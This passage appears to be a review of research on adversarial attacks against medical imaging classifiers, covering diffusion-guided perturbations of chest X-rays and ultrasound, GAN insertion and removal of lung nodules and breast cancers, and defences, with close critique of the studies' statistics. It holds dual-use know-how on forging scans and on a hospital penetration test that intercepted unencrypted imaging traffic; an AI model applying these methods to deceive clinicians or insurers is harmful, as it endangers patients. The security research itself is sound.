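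An attacker has more reason to alter pixels when one party supplies the image and another runs the classifier. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine an insurer that puts every photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before it pays for surgery. The dermatologist controls the photograph but has no access to the insurer's software or its output, and so can influence the result only by changing the pixels. A drug company that submits scans to a regulator is in the same position if the regulator measures tumours by algorithm. The 2018 paper also describes altering the image as it is taken, by putting a patterned patch on the camera lens.

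Rerunning the classifier on the untouched scan would also expose a false report, because the result would contradict it, whereas a perturbed scan gives the same wrong answer every time. Bortsova and colleagues expected fraud with perturbed scans to be harder to detect than false diagnostic codes for much the same reason.

Swapping in another patient's scan is even easier, and the Texas and Wuxi frauds worked that way. Finlayson and colleagues replied in 2018 that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a swap by comparing each submission with the patient's earlier images and with everyone else's. A perturbed scan would pass both checks because it is the patient's own. They also pointed to borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the diagnosis and no reviewer could prove the software wrong.

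These arguments concern what a fraudster could gain, but in 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care. Bortsova and colleagues expected pixel changes to be more likely than forged lesions because realistic lesions were so hard to make. That argument has weakened because text-guided editors now make it easy. Pixel changes still have at least one advantage for a dishonest doctor who has to treat the patient, because the image still shows the patient's real condition to anyone who opens it later.

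## Testing a classifier with changes made by a generative model

A pixel attack can add any pattern to a scan as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit. The resulting patterns rarely look like anything an X-ray machine would produce, so a classifier's errors on these images are weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary differences in positioning, exposure and anatomy.

Testers can have a generator make the changes instead. The attack searches over the instructions that steer the generator. Because the generator produces every candidate image, each one should resemble the scans it learned from. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried this on chest X-rays and had a clinician check the results.

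### How the search works

The generator was Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image diffusion model. The attack kept the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed and changed only the text encoder, the network that turns a written prompt into the numbers that steer the generator. The prompt was "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word whose meaning is learned during the attack.

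Each round has five steps:

1. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and expand it again, compresses the patient's X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀.
2. The software mixes in random noise n, giving z_t = √α · z₀ + √(1−α) · n. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the scan survives.
3. The generator, steered by the prompt, makes a prediction n̂ of the noise, and the software removes it: ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1−α) · n̂) / √α.
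4. The autoencoder expands ẑ₀ into an image, and the classifier scores it.
5. The software calculates which changes to the text encoder would make the score more wrong, and applies them.

Substituting the formula in step 2 into the one in step 3 gives

ẑ₀ = z₀ + √((1−α)/α) · (n − n̂)

The new image is therefore the old one plus a multiple of the generator's error in predicting the noise. The multiple is about 0.1 at α = 0.99 and 1 at α = 0.5. With little noise, the patient's anatomy stays in place whatever the prompt. But no generator predicts noise perfectly, so the image changes somewhat even without an attack.

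For a single disease, the attack pushes the classifier's score, p, towards the wrong answer by lowering the loss −(1−y) log p − y log(1−p), where y is 1 if the disease is present. For many diseases, it raises the classifier's ordinary loss across 15 labels and adds a penalty when a second network, VGG19, detects a visible difference from the original scan. This version succeeds when the classifier misses every finding on the scan's label.

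Among the images that fool the classifier on a single disease, the method keeps the one with the smallest squared difference from the original. It sets no limit on that difference, whereas in a pixel attack the tester decides in advance how much any pixel may change. The closest successful image could therefore still show a changed lung.

The generator's training on medical scans also matters. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) prompted the standard Stable Diffusion for X-rays with and without fluid around the lung. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.51, about chance. After they adapted the generator with ten hand-picked X-rays, the AUC was 0.98. Pal and colleagues don't state which version they used. If it had no medical training, the realism of their images comes mainly from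 the scans they started with.

### Results against the pixel attacks

The researchers attacked three standard network designs, first on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and then on many diseases at once. These are the AUCs:

| Task and classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
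| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The generator attack reduced classifier performance the most in every row, and its images were also the most similar to the originals on two measures. SSIM measures structural similarity, and identical images score 1. The generator attack averaged 0.908, against 0.849 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.812 for PGD and 0.516 for FGSM. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure the distance between images, and identical images score 0. The generator attack averaged 0.167, against 0.240 for Carlini-Wagner, the best of the pixel attacks.

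The pixel attacks were oddly weak, though. PGD did less damage than one-step FGSM in three of the table's six rows. Bortsova and colleagues treat this as a sign of a flawed test when the attacker has the model's weights. PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' chest classifier to 0% in 2018, but in Pal and colleagues' test it barely affected ResNet on atelectasis, despite leaving visible noise. Pal and colleagues don't report how large they allowed the pixel changes to be. The table is therefore weak evidence that a generator attack beats a well-run pixel attack.

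It is also unclear which images the AUCs cover. According to the paper, the researchers kept the successful images for evaluation. In the atelectasis test, an attack succeeds if a diseased scan scores at most 0.5 or a healthy one scores above 0.5. If every image were a success, every diseased scan would score below every healthy one and the AUC would be 0. The AUCs of 0.389 to 0.565 must therefore include failed attacks, or images made against one classifier and scored by another. The paper gives no attack success rate that would settle this.

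The success rule also compares the classifier's answer with the scan's label, so X-rays that the classifier had misread before they were altered could count as successes. This could matter a lot for EfficientNet, whose AUC on unaltered atelectasis scans was only 0.678.

### Why a clinician has to look

If a classifier changes its answer after a generative model alters an image, the new answer is an error if the image still shows the same disease. But the generative model may have added or erased a finding, in which case the new answer may be correct.

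Similarity scores can't show which of these happened, because a small nodule covers few pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. Small changes altered the digit an image showed without changing the classifier's answer. Classifiers hardened against pixel attacks were vulnerable to this, and their accuracy, judged by what the altered images showed, could fall to the level of random guessing. A test that keeps only the images where the classifier's answer changed would miss all of these errors.

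Diffusion models can alter an image enough to change its diagnosis. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a diffusion model edited retinal photographs to make healthy eyes look diseased and diseased eyes look healthy. Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 altered photographs. They were right on 81% of the real ones and gave the intended diagnosis on 78% of the altered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A classifier that changed its answer on the altered photographs would usually have been right to do so.

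In Pal and colleagues' study, the clinician's reading stayed the same after the changes for 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the many-disease images. The classifier's wrong answers on images whose reading stayed the same are real errors, assuming the original labels were right.

The classifier may not have been wrong on some of the other 26.2% of the many-disease images. Suppose a classifier reads 100 scans correctly and an attack flips 80 of the answers. If the diagnosis changed in 26.2% of those 80 images, only about 59 of the flips are certain to be errors. The true attack success rate could be anywhere from 59% to 80%, because the classifier's new answer could still be wrong for a changed image. For example, it could report emphysema where the clinician now sees fluid.

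Clinicians also change their minds about scans that nobody has altered. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, three readers read the same children's X-rays twice and changed their reading on 4.5% to 16% of them. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists changed theirs on 17% to 32% of lung CT scans (11 to 21 of 65). By these standards, the 4.1% of single-disease images with a changed reading is no more than ordinary inconsistency. The 26.2% is above the X-ray range but within the CT range.

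Judging more diseases would also raise the figure. If a reader considers 15 findings and has an independent 2% chance of changing her mind on each, she will change at least one on 26% of images. The paper doesn't state whether one changed finding was enough to count, so the many-disease attack may not distort any particular finding more than the atelectasis attack does.

The paper mentions only one clinician, doesn't say how many images were read, and reports the 73.8% only in its abstract. The smallest samples that could produce these percentages are 49 images with 2 changed readings for the single-disease figure, and 42 images with 11 for the many-disease one. At those sizes, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of changed readings would be about 1% to 14% and 15% to 41%, respectively. Pal and colleagues call the check an initial assessment and recommend repeating it with several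 radiologists.

Other studies offer better designs. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years' experience rated 70 altered and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. The real ones often received middling marks for realism too, so the altered ones' middling marks would have been hard to interpret without that comparison. Ghosh and colleagues had three medical interns rate the results of their background attack and measured how much the interns agreed beyond chance. A stronger check would combine these designs and have the clinicians read some unaltered scans twice, to measure how often their readings of the same scan change.

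### The missing control

The standard control for a pixel attack is random noise of the same strength. The equivalent for a generative attack is to send each scan through the autoencoder and generator with an ordinary prompt and no attack. Pal and colleagues report no such control, so their AUCs reflect the effects of both the attack and the reconstruction.

Reconstruction alone can severely reduce a classifier's performance. In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) added noise to 520 mammogram crops and had a diffusion model remove it, without any attack. They then tested the reconstructed crops on classifiers trained to tell benign from malignant lesions. When noise was added up to the halfway point of the noising process, the AUC for masses fell from 0.802 to 0.461, below chance, and scores shifted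 towards malignant. A tester who saw only the lower AUC might well conclude that someone had attacked the classifier.

When the noising went only 5% of the way, the AUC across all lesions rose by just 0.004, but the classifiers still changed their answer on 26.5% of the crops. Small changes to an image can move scores across the threshold without much affecting how lesions rank, so testers need the control both for counting flipped answers and for measuring AUC. Bertrand and Cardei's diffusion model was fairly small and was trained on only 2,494 crops, and they expect a larger one to preserve more.

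The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion does less harm. When Chambon and colleagues passed chest X-rays through it without noise or an attack, a classifier's AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.807 for atelectasis but fell from 0.766 to 0.728 for lung lesions. The reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.93 on one collection and 0.85 on another. The SSIM of 0.908 for Pal and colleagues' attacked images lies between these values, so the autoencoder may account for most of the visible difference from the originals.

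Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026), in *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, found no significant difference between classifiers trained on original images and classifiers trained on reconstructions, across five autoencoders and four medical collections. Their classifiers could adapt to the reconstructions during training, but a classifier already installed in a hospital can't. With a different autoencoder, *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) found that a chest X-ray classifier often gave lower disease scores after reconstruction. Reconstruction alone could therefore remove some findings from a classifier's output, without any attack.

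The autoencoder alone probably can't explain a fall from 0.793 to 0.389 on atelectasis. The noise step might explain part of it, but Pal and colleagues don't report how much noise they added. The control would have taken little extra work, since it uses the same software with the search switched off.

### Breast ultrasound

Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, attacked breast ultrasound classifiers in much the same way. They also changed only the text encoder, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without medical training, and started from prompts such as "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast". They limited the noise to the first 50 steps of the noising process, which mostly affect edges and fine texture. Using 100 steps didn't raise the attack's success rate, and using 20 lowered it from 97% to 83% in the configuration they tested.

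The researchers attacked only images that the classifier had read correctly, so their success rates don't count images it had already misread. The rates ranged from 74% to 98% across three public collections and three classifiers. An older method that runs projected gradient descent (PGD) inside a diffusion model succeeded on every image in six of the nine combinations of collection and classifier, but left a visible noise texture.

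Assuming the usual 1,000 steps, noise from 50 steps is probably close to the lightest setting in Bertrand and Cardei's experiment, where reconstruction alone changed about a quarter of the answers, well below 74%. The comparison is rough because ultrasound differs from mammography and the two generators differ, but it suggests that most of the changed answers came from the attack.

Medghalchi and colleagues describe their images as clinically natural, but no clinician checked them, so it is unknown how many still showed the same diagnosis. They also calculated image similarity only on successful attacks, which favours an attack that works only on easy cases. Some of the scores look wrong too. On the smallest collection, the PGD images for one classifier averaged 0.11 on SSIM, meaning they barely resembled the originals, but 0.07 on LPIPS, meaning they were nearly identical to them. This was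 probably an averaging error.

Both attacks need the classifier's weights, but future attacks may not. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a search through a diffusion model that needs only the classifier's accept-or-reject decisions, although the researchers tested it on everyday photographs.

### Changing the report instead of the image

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) generated test images without needing access to the classifier. They reduced each chest X-ray's written report to a list of up to 17 findings, changed the list, and rewrote the report to match. A version of Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays then generated a new image from the text. The 3,590 test X-rays yielded 14,360 wholly generated images.

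In some reports, the researchers swapped one sign of a disease for another sign of the same disease, and the seven classifiers they tested misclassified an average of 47.3% of the resulting images. In the other reports, they added a finding from a second disease, and the error rate was 88.2%. The overall error rate was 80.1%.

The 88.2% figure is misleading because a classifier that reports the added disease is reading the image correctly. Rafferty and colleagues counted the answer as right only if the original and added diseases were the classifier's top two choices out of six. Picking two of the six at random would fail that test 93.3% of the time. For the 6,480 of the 14,360 images that were made from healthy X-rays, the rule as written requires the classifier to put both "healthy" and a disease in its top two.

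The 47.3% figure is more informative because the disease should stay the same. But the researchers generated no images from unaltered reports, and no clinician read the generated images. Some of the errors may come from the classifiers' weak performance even on real X-rays, where their AUC for cancer was between 0.62 and 0.74, or from the generator failing to draw what the report described.

Rafferty and colleagues also concluded that classifiers that resist pixel attacks can be more vulnerable to changes made by a generative model. The seven overall error rates lie between 76.1% and 82.2%, a narrow range for ranking the classifiers.

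### Which defences carry over

Pal and colleagues tested three defences known from pixel attacks: smoothing the image, JPEG compression, and adversarial training with a mix of 50% or 75% attacked images. The AUCs below are for the many-disease EfficientNet classifier, which scored 0.799 on unaltered scans.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
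| Smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Smoothing and compression should work worse against a generator than against pixel attacks, because a generator's changes can follow the anatomy instead of varying from pixel to pixel. In this experiment they did almost nothing against any attack, even the pixel attacks that left visible noise, so the results don't show whether a cleaning method that stops pixel attacks would fail against a generator. Cleaning might work better against Medghalchi and colleagues' attack, which concentrates on fine texture, but Medghalchi and colleagues tested no defences.

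The stronger adversarial training helped about as much against the generator's images as against pixel attacks. It raised the classifier's AUC by 0.092 on the generator's images, compared with 0.058 for FGSM, 0.103 for PGD and 0.091 for Carlini-Wagner. Pal and colleagues conclude that the generator's images were the hardest to defend against. The final AUC was lowest on those images, but it was also lowest on them to begin with.

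The paper describes adding the generated images to the training set, so it doesn't show that a classifier trained only against pixel attacks would resist changes made by a generator. Even after the stronger training, the AUC of 0.536 was barely better than chance. The paper also doesn't report the retrained classifiers' AUC on unaltered scans, which a hospital would need to know before accepting the defence.

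## Testing a classifier with lesions added or removed

The attacks described so far try to leave the visible disease unchanged. Adding or removing lesions changes it on purpose, so a classifier can read the edited scan correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Most later work builds on two studies, one of lung CT and one of mammograms. Both teams concluded that their edits had fooled a classifier, but their evidence differs.

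### Lung cancer in CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added nodules to some lung scans and removed them from others. A nodule is a small round mass of tissue. Most under 8 mm across are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer. A lung CT can have more than 157 million points, far too many for a GAN of the time to generate at once. The software therefore cut out a small cube around one spot, blanked out its centre and filled the gap to match the surrounding tissue, a technique called inpainting.

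The researchers trained two GANs on scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection. One was trained on nodules 10 to 16 mm across, so it filled every gap in a scan with a large nodule. The other was trained on harmless spots under 3 mm, so it filled the gap with tissue that looked healthy. The training did not involve the screening model that the researchers later attacked.

They also ran a penetration test in a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. This appears to be the test behind the US Department of Health and Human Services' 2019 briefing. The team took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the hospital's imaging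 software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them its customers don't normally encrypt this traffic. The radiologists in the study read scans from the public collection, so none diagnosed an image forged inside the hospital.

In the first trial, three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some had been altered. Ten unaltered scans showed cancer, ten unaltered scans showed none, 30 had cancer added and 30 had it removed. The researchers also tested a lung-cancer screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 on the same scans. For the second trial, they told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type.

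| Share of forged scans that deceived the readers | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, radiologists only | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed, radiologists only | 94% | 87% |
| Cancer added, radiologists and model averaged | 99.2% | 70% |
| Cancer removed, radiologists and model averaged | 95.8% | 90% |

The paper gives both pairs of figures without explaining why they differ. The lower pair matches an average over the three radiologists and the screening model, counting the model as fooled every time. Since a warning can't change a program's answer, the upper pair is the better measure of how much the warning helped people. It is based on only 15 readings of each type after the warning. The radiologists got 9 wrong for added cancers and 13 wrong for removed ones.

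The warning therefore helped with added cancers but hardly at all with removed ones, which leave a suspicious reader nothing to inspect. When the radiologists judged individual locations in the second trial, they recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 unchanged locations.

The patient-by-patient counts from the first trial give somewhat lower success rates for removing cancers than the headline figures. Radiologists still found cancer in 9 of 90 readings of scans with cancer removed, so the removals fooled them 90% of the time instead of 94%. The screening model still found cancer in 4 of 30 patients, although the text gives its failure rate as 100%. For added cancers, the counts match the headline figures, with the model reporting cancer in all 30 patients and the radiologists in 89 of 90 readings. The radiologists thought about a third of the added cancers needed immediate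 surgery or a biopsy.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting real nodules from other patients into ten scans, and asked one of the radiologists to pick out the fakes. The radiologist caught all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

All the test scans came from the same collection as the training data, which probably helped the forgeries blend in. Mirsky and colleagues argued that more radiologists wouldn't have changed the results, because the three they tested agreed so closely. But close agreement among three people doesn't show how a more experienced panel would have done.

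### Cancer in mammograms

Zhou and colleagues altered whole mammograms instead of small cubes. Each of their two generators takes in a mammogram and puts out another of the same size. A generator first learned to copy its input almost exactly. Adversarial training then followed. For the generator that hides cancer, the aim was to minimise

−log D(G(y)) + ‖G(y) − y‖² / ‖y‖²

Here y is a mammogram with cancer, G(y) is the altered version, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is a genuine cancer-free mammogram. The first term rewards images that the discriminator judges likely to be genuine and cancer-free, and the second penalises any change, so the generator does best by altering only the tissue that shows the cancer. The researchers trained the other generator separately, with the roles of the two groups swapped.

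To speed up training, the researchers started the discriminator from the weights of the finished cancer classifier. The generators therefore trained against a network that initially processed mammograms just as the classifier did, which complicates the results.

The edits reversed 251 (69.1%) of the classifier's 363 correct answers, including 42 on cancers. Its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.94 when measured against labels switched to match the edits. At its threshold, it had found only 59.5% of the genuine cancers. These results might suggest that the inserted cancers were much easier to see than real ones.

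The counts don't quite support that. Of the 364 images with inserted cancer, the classifier flagged 209 that it had previously cleared, plus an unknown number of the 45 it had wrongly flagged before. It therefore found between 57% and 70% of the inserted cancers, about the same as for real ones. The bigger difference seems to be in the images with cancer removed. If the 30 images whose cancer the classifier had originally missed still scored below the threshold after removal, it cleared 72 of these 74 images (97%), compared with 87.6% of the genuinely cancer-free ones, so it probably scored the forged healthy images as less suspicious than real ones.

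One possible reason is that the generator learned from the discriminator what the classifier associates with health. Another is that any pass through the generator smooths away fine texture that the classifier mistakes for cancer. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by running the classifier on output from the first stage of training, when the generator only copied its input, but they report no such control.

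### Why the lower resolution gave 0.79

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of 1024 × 832 pixels instead of 1728 × 1408. The classifier's AUC was again 0.82 on genuine images but only 0.79 on altered ones. They concluded that the high-resolution fakes were more likely to fool the classifier.

The attack success rate doesn't support this. At the lower resolution, the fakes reversed 38 of 43 correct cancer findings and 202 of 303 correct clearances, or 69.4% in all, almost exactly the same as before. The two measures can differ because the success rate depends only on whether a score is above or below the threshold. For example, if three inserted cancers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.45 and a forged healthy image scores 0.2, two of the three cancers cross the threshold of 0.5 and the AUC is 1. If the third cancer scores 0.05 instead, two still cross, but the AUC falls to 0.67. The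 success rate also leaves out images that the classifier misread before the attack, which the AUC includes.

The lower AUC therefore suggests that the classifier failed to recognise some of the low-resolution edits and ranked a fair number of "cancers" below "healthy" images. The problem was probably in what the generators drew, because the classifier read real cancers equally well at both resolutions. Pixel size is also a plausible cause. On the larger of the original image formats, a 10 mm mass spans about 60 pixels at the higher resolution and 36 at the lower, and a half-millimetre calcium deposit spans three pixels at the higher and fewer than two at the lower. About a quarter of the cancers in the study were calcifications.

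Detectors find nodules from some generators much more often than nodules from others. *NodMAISI* (2025) tested one nodule detector on real CT scans and on scans from two generators. The detector found all 43 real nodules under 10 mm, 30 of 43 in one generator's scans, and 2 of 43 in the other's.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.79 is hard to explain by chance in which test images were chosen. The rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.92 to 0.96 and 0.74 to 0.84 if the images are treated as independent. The gap might instead come from chance in training, because GAN training is unstable and the comparison uses one pair of generators at each resolution.

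### Whether radiologists recognised the altered mammograms

Five breast radiologists then judged whether mammograms were genuine, in five sessions. In the first, they looked at 100 images they knew were genuine. In the second, they judged another 100 without knowing that all of them were genuine, and three of the five recognised only 53% to 60% as genuine. The third session mixed 218 genuine and 218 altered images. In the fourth, a training session, each radiologist studied 100 genuine images beside their altered versions and a picture of the difference. The fifth repeated the test with 440 new images.

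| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised before lesson | Genuine images recognised before lesson | Fakes recognised after lesson | Genuine images recognised after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues report in their abstract that radiologists recognised 29% to 71% of the fakes before the lesson, but this range means little without the radiologists' error rates on genuine images. The radiologist with 13 years' experience recognised 51% of the fakes but also mistook 35% of the genuine images for fakes. After the lesson, those figures rose to 65% and 51%, so she had become more suspicious without getting better at telling fakes from genuine images. The least experienced radiologist performed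 close to chance both times. Only the one with 12 years' experience clearly improved, catching 16 percentage points more fakes while still accepting nearly all the genuine images.

Two of the radiologists also read the low-resolution images before the lesson. One recognised 61% of the low-resolution fakes and 29% of the high-resolution ones, while the other recognised 31% and 51%. Zhou and colleagues considered the high-resolution fakes harder to spot overall, but only the first radiologist's results fit that conclusion.

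The classifier had judged what disease the images showed, but the radiologists were asked only whether the images were real or fabricated. The study therefore doesn't show whether a radiologist would have seen cancer where the classifier did.

### Fooled, or right about a false picture?

There is a good case that Zhou and colleagues' classifier was fooled. Its training labels came from biopsies and at least a year of follow-up, so they recorded whether the women had cancer, not how a radiologist described the image. Hospitals buy such products to learn which patients have cancer. By that standard, a negative result for a woman with cancer is wrong, even if her altered mammogram looks healthy.

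The classifier learned a link between appearance and disease that holds only when the images are genuine. In the CT study, three radiologists made the same mistake on the same scans because the images did show a nodule. They had interpreted the images correctly. If a second model developed independently of the generators detects the same nodule, it has presumably interpreted the image correctly too.

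Researchers who edit scans for other purposes assume that a classifier's answer should change with the visible disease. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, built an editor that inserts or removes a named finding while preserving the rest of the X-ray. It met their criteria on 1,136 of 1,200 insertions and 1,108 of 1,200 removals, and blinded readers accepted 93.3% of a sample of 240. In that study, a completed change counts as a success. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used edited X-rays to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, which are features that go along with a disease in the training data but aren't signs of it. That use makes sense only if the assumption is correct.

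*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* describes a method for removing lesions from mammograms. The researchers chose not to compare a classifier's answers before and after the edit because they thought the comparison would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

In the CT-GAN study, the model seems to have read a false image correctly, because radiologists who didn't know about the tampering gave the same diagnosis. It is unclear whether the same is true of the mammograms. Some of the 251 reversals may come from patterns that only this classifier responds to, which the generators could have learned from a discriminator that began as a copy of it. Those reversals would be real errors, of the same type as in a pixel attack. To find out, radiologists would have to diagnose the altered mammograms without knowing about the edits.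 Zhou and colleagues recommended studying how such images affect radiologists' diagnoses.

### Lesions placed by text-guided editors

Few studies so far seem to have directly tested diagnostic models on lesions added by the newer text-guided editors. In one, *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), Peng, Lam and colleagues asked Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image editor, to add a small calcified granuloma (usually a harmless scar from an old infection) to 100 normal chest X-rays, and left 100 pneumonia X-rays unedited. After the edits, a pneumonia classifier's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.957, and the average probability of "normal" it gave the edited X-rays fell from 0.754 to 0.721.

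As a control, the same editor removed only lettering and side markers. The AUC was 0.967, so passing an image through the editor did not by itself harm performance. The small shift after the editor added granulomas is therefore probably a response to the granulomas. Peng and colleagues treat it as a weakness, since a granuloma isn't pneumonia. But the classifier could only label an X-ray normal or pneumonia, and one with a granuloma isn't entirely normal either.

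In photographs of the eye, the researchers had the editor add a pattern in which deeper blood vessels show through the retina. The edit left the disease in place, but a classifier's probability for the correct diagnosis fell from 0.996 to 0.822 for one retinal disease and from 0.983 to 0.857 for another. With a milder version of the pattern, the probabilities for most diagnoses changed much less.

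When an edit adds or removes the finding a classifier looks for, the classifier's output tends to change to match. *PRISM* (2025), which presents a language-guided editor built on Stable Diffusion, ran a classifier on images before and after each edit. In the examples shown, only the targeted finding crossed the classifier's threshold, and reconstructing an image without an edit barely changed the outputs. The paper calls the classifier robust for this reason, but a security tester could report the same scores as a successful attack.

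Many edits fail. *MedEBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared seven text-guided editors on 1,182 pairs of images and instructions and found consistent patterns of failure, including changes to the wrong part of the anatomy. If a classifier keeps its answer after a failed edit, that isn't evidence of robustness. Filtering out the failures creates the opposite bias, making classifiers look easier to fool than they are. To build its collection of forged scans, *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) revised the editing instructions until a Gemini model identified the intended condition, and Chiu and colleagues used a similar loop. Other models are likely to identify the condition in images selected this way as well.

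Vision-language models can continue to report a lesion after it has been removed from an image. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) painted out 219 lesions using inpainting software rather than a text-guided editor, then asked nine of the newest models questions such as "Is there a polyp?" With the lesion present, they answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly. After its removal, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of images, compared with 9% to 31% of unedited images without a lesion.

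The edits may explain part of this. Two trainee doctors couldn't tell edited from unedited images (AUC 0.54 to 0.55), yet they saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images, so some signs of disease had probably survived. In colonoscopy images, where the trainees' readings did suggest that the erasure had worked, the nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. Gurram's explanation is that the models treat a question naming a finding as evidence that the finding is there.

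Counting successful attacks would misrepresent this result. Each patient had the lesion, so a model that still reports an erased polyp is right about the patient, and the attack counts as a failure. By that measure, a program that always answered "yes" would be perfectly resistant to removal. Gurram therefore uses a control edit, made with the same tool and in the same shape but elsewhere in the image, so that the lesion stays intact. The useful figure is how much more often a model denies the lesion after the lesion is erased than after the control edit. The difference was 27 to 47 percentage points for the nine models, and it would be zero for the program that always answers "yes".

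### Why more robust training doesn't help

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep a scan's original label after an attack. This makes sense only if the scan still shows the same disease. If an attacker adds a forged tumour to a scan of a healthy breast, keeping the "healthy" label teaches the classifier that tumours that look like this are harmless, while changing the label to "cancer" only reinforces the answer it already gives.

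A model given only the pixels cannot tell a forged scan from a real one if the forgery is good enough. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 X-rays that show a fracture, and 20 are forgeries that look just like the rest. A classifier that reports a fracture every time is wrong about 20 claimants, while one trained to report no fracture on such images is wrong about the other 980.

Training a classifier to ignore small pixel changes can make it more likely to miss an added or removed lesion. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to keep the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than 8 grey levels. A faint nodule that is 6 levels brighter than the lung around it falls within that limit, so the classifier is trained to give the same answer with and without the nodule. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers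 trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true content of an image.

A classifier that resists small changes to an image can also miss changes that alter the correct answer, as an experiment on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* shows. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. When changes within that size turned one digit into another, its labels matched those of human judges on 60% of the images altered by software and 12% of those altered by hand. Handwritten digits are much simpler than scans, but the conflict between ignoring small changes and detecting meaningful ones doesn't depend on the type of image.

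Training on edited scans can also teach a model to treat any sign of editing as evidence that there is no lesion. This happened when Gurram trained a small model on erased lesions alone. When another part of the image was edited with a tool that was not used in the training data, the model reported 43% of the lesions still there as absent. Adding harmless edits to the training data cut this to between 16% and 23%.

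If forged lesions differ detectably from real ones, a model can learn to tell them apart, but its developer is then building a forgery detector. Mirsky argues in *The Integrity of Medical AI* that conventional security protects hospitals better than algorithms do. The CT-GAN paper similarly recommends encrypting traffic between scanners and the archive, keeping the archive off the open internet, and having the scanner sign each image.

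Tsai and colleagues' chest physician pointed out that follow-up tests are a further check, but they only help with added findings. The radiologists in the CT study wanted follow-up for every added cancer, whereas a removed cancer gives the doctor no reason to order any.

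## Testing a classifier with wholly generated scans

A wholly generated scan doesn't show a real patient and has no original to compare it with. The classifier scores it like any other image and has no output to indicate that the patient isn't real.

Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022), in *RoentGen*, ran a chest X-ray classifier on images from the standard Stable Diffusion model, which had not been trained for medical imaging. The classifier gave every image a full set of disease scores, but the average AUC was 0.50, so the scores were no better than chance at identifying the requested diseases.

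### Comparing the classifier's answer with the prompt

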